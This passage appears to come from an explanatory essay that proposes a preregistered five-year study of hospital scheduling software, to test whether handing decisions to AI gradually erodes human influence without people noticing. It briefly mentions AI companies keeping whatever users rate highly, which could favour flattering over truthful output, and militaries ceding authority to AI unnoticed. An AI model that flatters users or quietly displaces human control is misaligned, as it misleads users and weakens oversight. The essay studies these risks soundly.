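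The narrowing gap is a warning, but the software may simply have become good at making rosters. The hospital could find out by asking nurses some questions that the supplier never sees, on dates the supplier can't predict. It could also compare the score with what nurses do. If satisfaction is rising while more nurses resign or swap shifts among themselves, the score has probably stopped reflecting their experience. Another check is whether satisfaction falls after a loss that everyone knows about, such as the closure of the staff nursery. If it stays at 92 percent, the score isn't sensitive to much.

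Competition could have a similar effect without any bonus, if AI companies keep whatever users rate highly. Sharma and colleagues describe how people working with AI could outcompete people working without it, even though the results fit human values less well. Davidson offers some reason for optimism, since customers will insist on truthful AI wherever they can check its answers, and that honesty might carry over to matters they can't check. If it does, AI systems would be one source of warning about a loss of human influence.

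Indicators are vulnerable too, because people can game them. If a bank rewarded its staff for overruling the loan program, they could collect the reward by rejecting a few good loans each week.

### A test fixed in advance

Researchers can publish their questions, indicators, time period and thresholds before they start, so that they don't explain away whatever they find. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends replacing the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe with narrower ones, such as how likely people are to detect a specified problem in time. It adds that false alarms and missed cases matter too.

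A test of this kind could begin with 200 hospitals that draw up their own rosters, half of which plan to introduce scheduling software the following year. Before it arrives, and every year for five years, researchers would ask the nurses in all 200:

- Gallup's question about satisfaction with freedom
- the World Values Survey's question about choice and control, from 1 to 10
- how much influence they have over when they work
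- what they would like to change about the roster, and whether it would change if most of the ward wanted it to

The indicators would be the share of planted roster errors that managers catch and correct, the share of wards' requests that change the roster, and the number of days needed to draw up a month's roster by hand. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes similarly tracking changes over time in armed forces, where it predicts that human control will decrease so subtly that people may not notice until they have already ceded authority.

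A fall would count only if it was at least ten percentage points larger in the hospitals with software than in the others or, for making rosters by hand, if the time needed at least doubled. A warning would count as timely if it came while a hospital could still stop using the software within six months. The researchers would also state beforehand what each result would count against.

| Result after five years | What it counts against |
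|---|---|
| Indicators fall no further in hospitals with software than in the others | The claim that handing decisions to software erodes influence |
| Indicators fall, then recover after nurses object | The claim that people can't correct the loss |
| Indicators and answers about control fall in the same year | The version in which people don't notice |
| Indicators fall, but satisfaction with freedom does not | The use of Gallup's question as an alarm |

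The hospitals would not have adopted software at random, so the researchers would need to compare hospitals of similar size and finances. Nurses on the same ward also tend to give similar answers, so the researchers would learn less from 1,000 nurses in ten hospitals than from 1,000 nurses in a hundred.

No single result would settle the question. Suppose the indicators have a 60 percent chance of falling under the gradual-loss scenario and a 20 percent chance under its rivals. If they held steady, the likelihood ratio would be 0.4/0.8, and a 20 percent belief in the scenario would again drop to 11 percent. Similar results from banks and benefit offices would lower it further, but they would not cover competition between states. Findings about today's scheduling software also may not apply to much more capable systems, and five years of data could not show that a loss was permanent.

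The test could also change what it measures. Jedlička notes that a prediction can defeat itself by prompting people to act. A hospital that saw its first-year results might renegotiate its contract and keep its scheduling staff, and its indicators would recover. The researchers should decide beforehand to record this as a loss that people noticed and corrected, and to note whether the hospital learned of it from the nurses' answers or from the planted errors.
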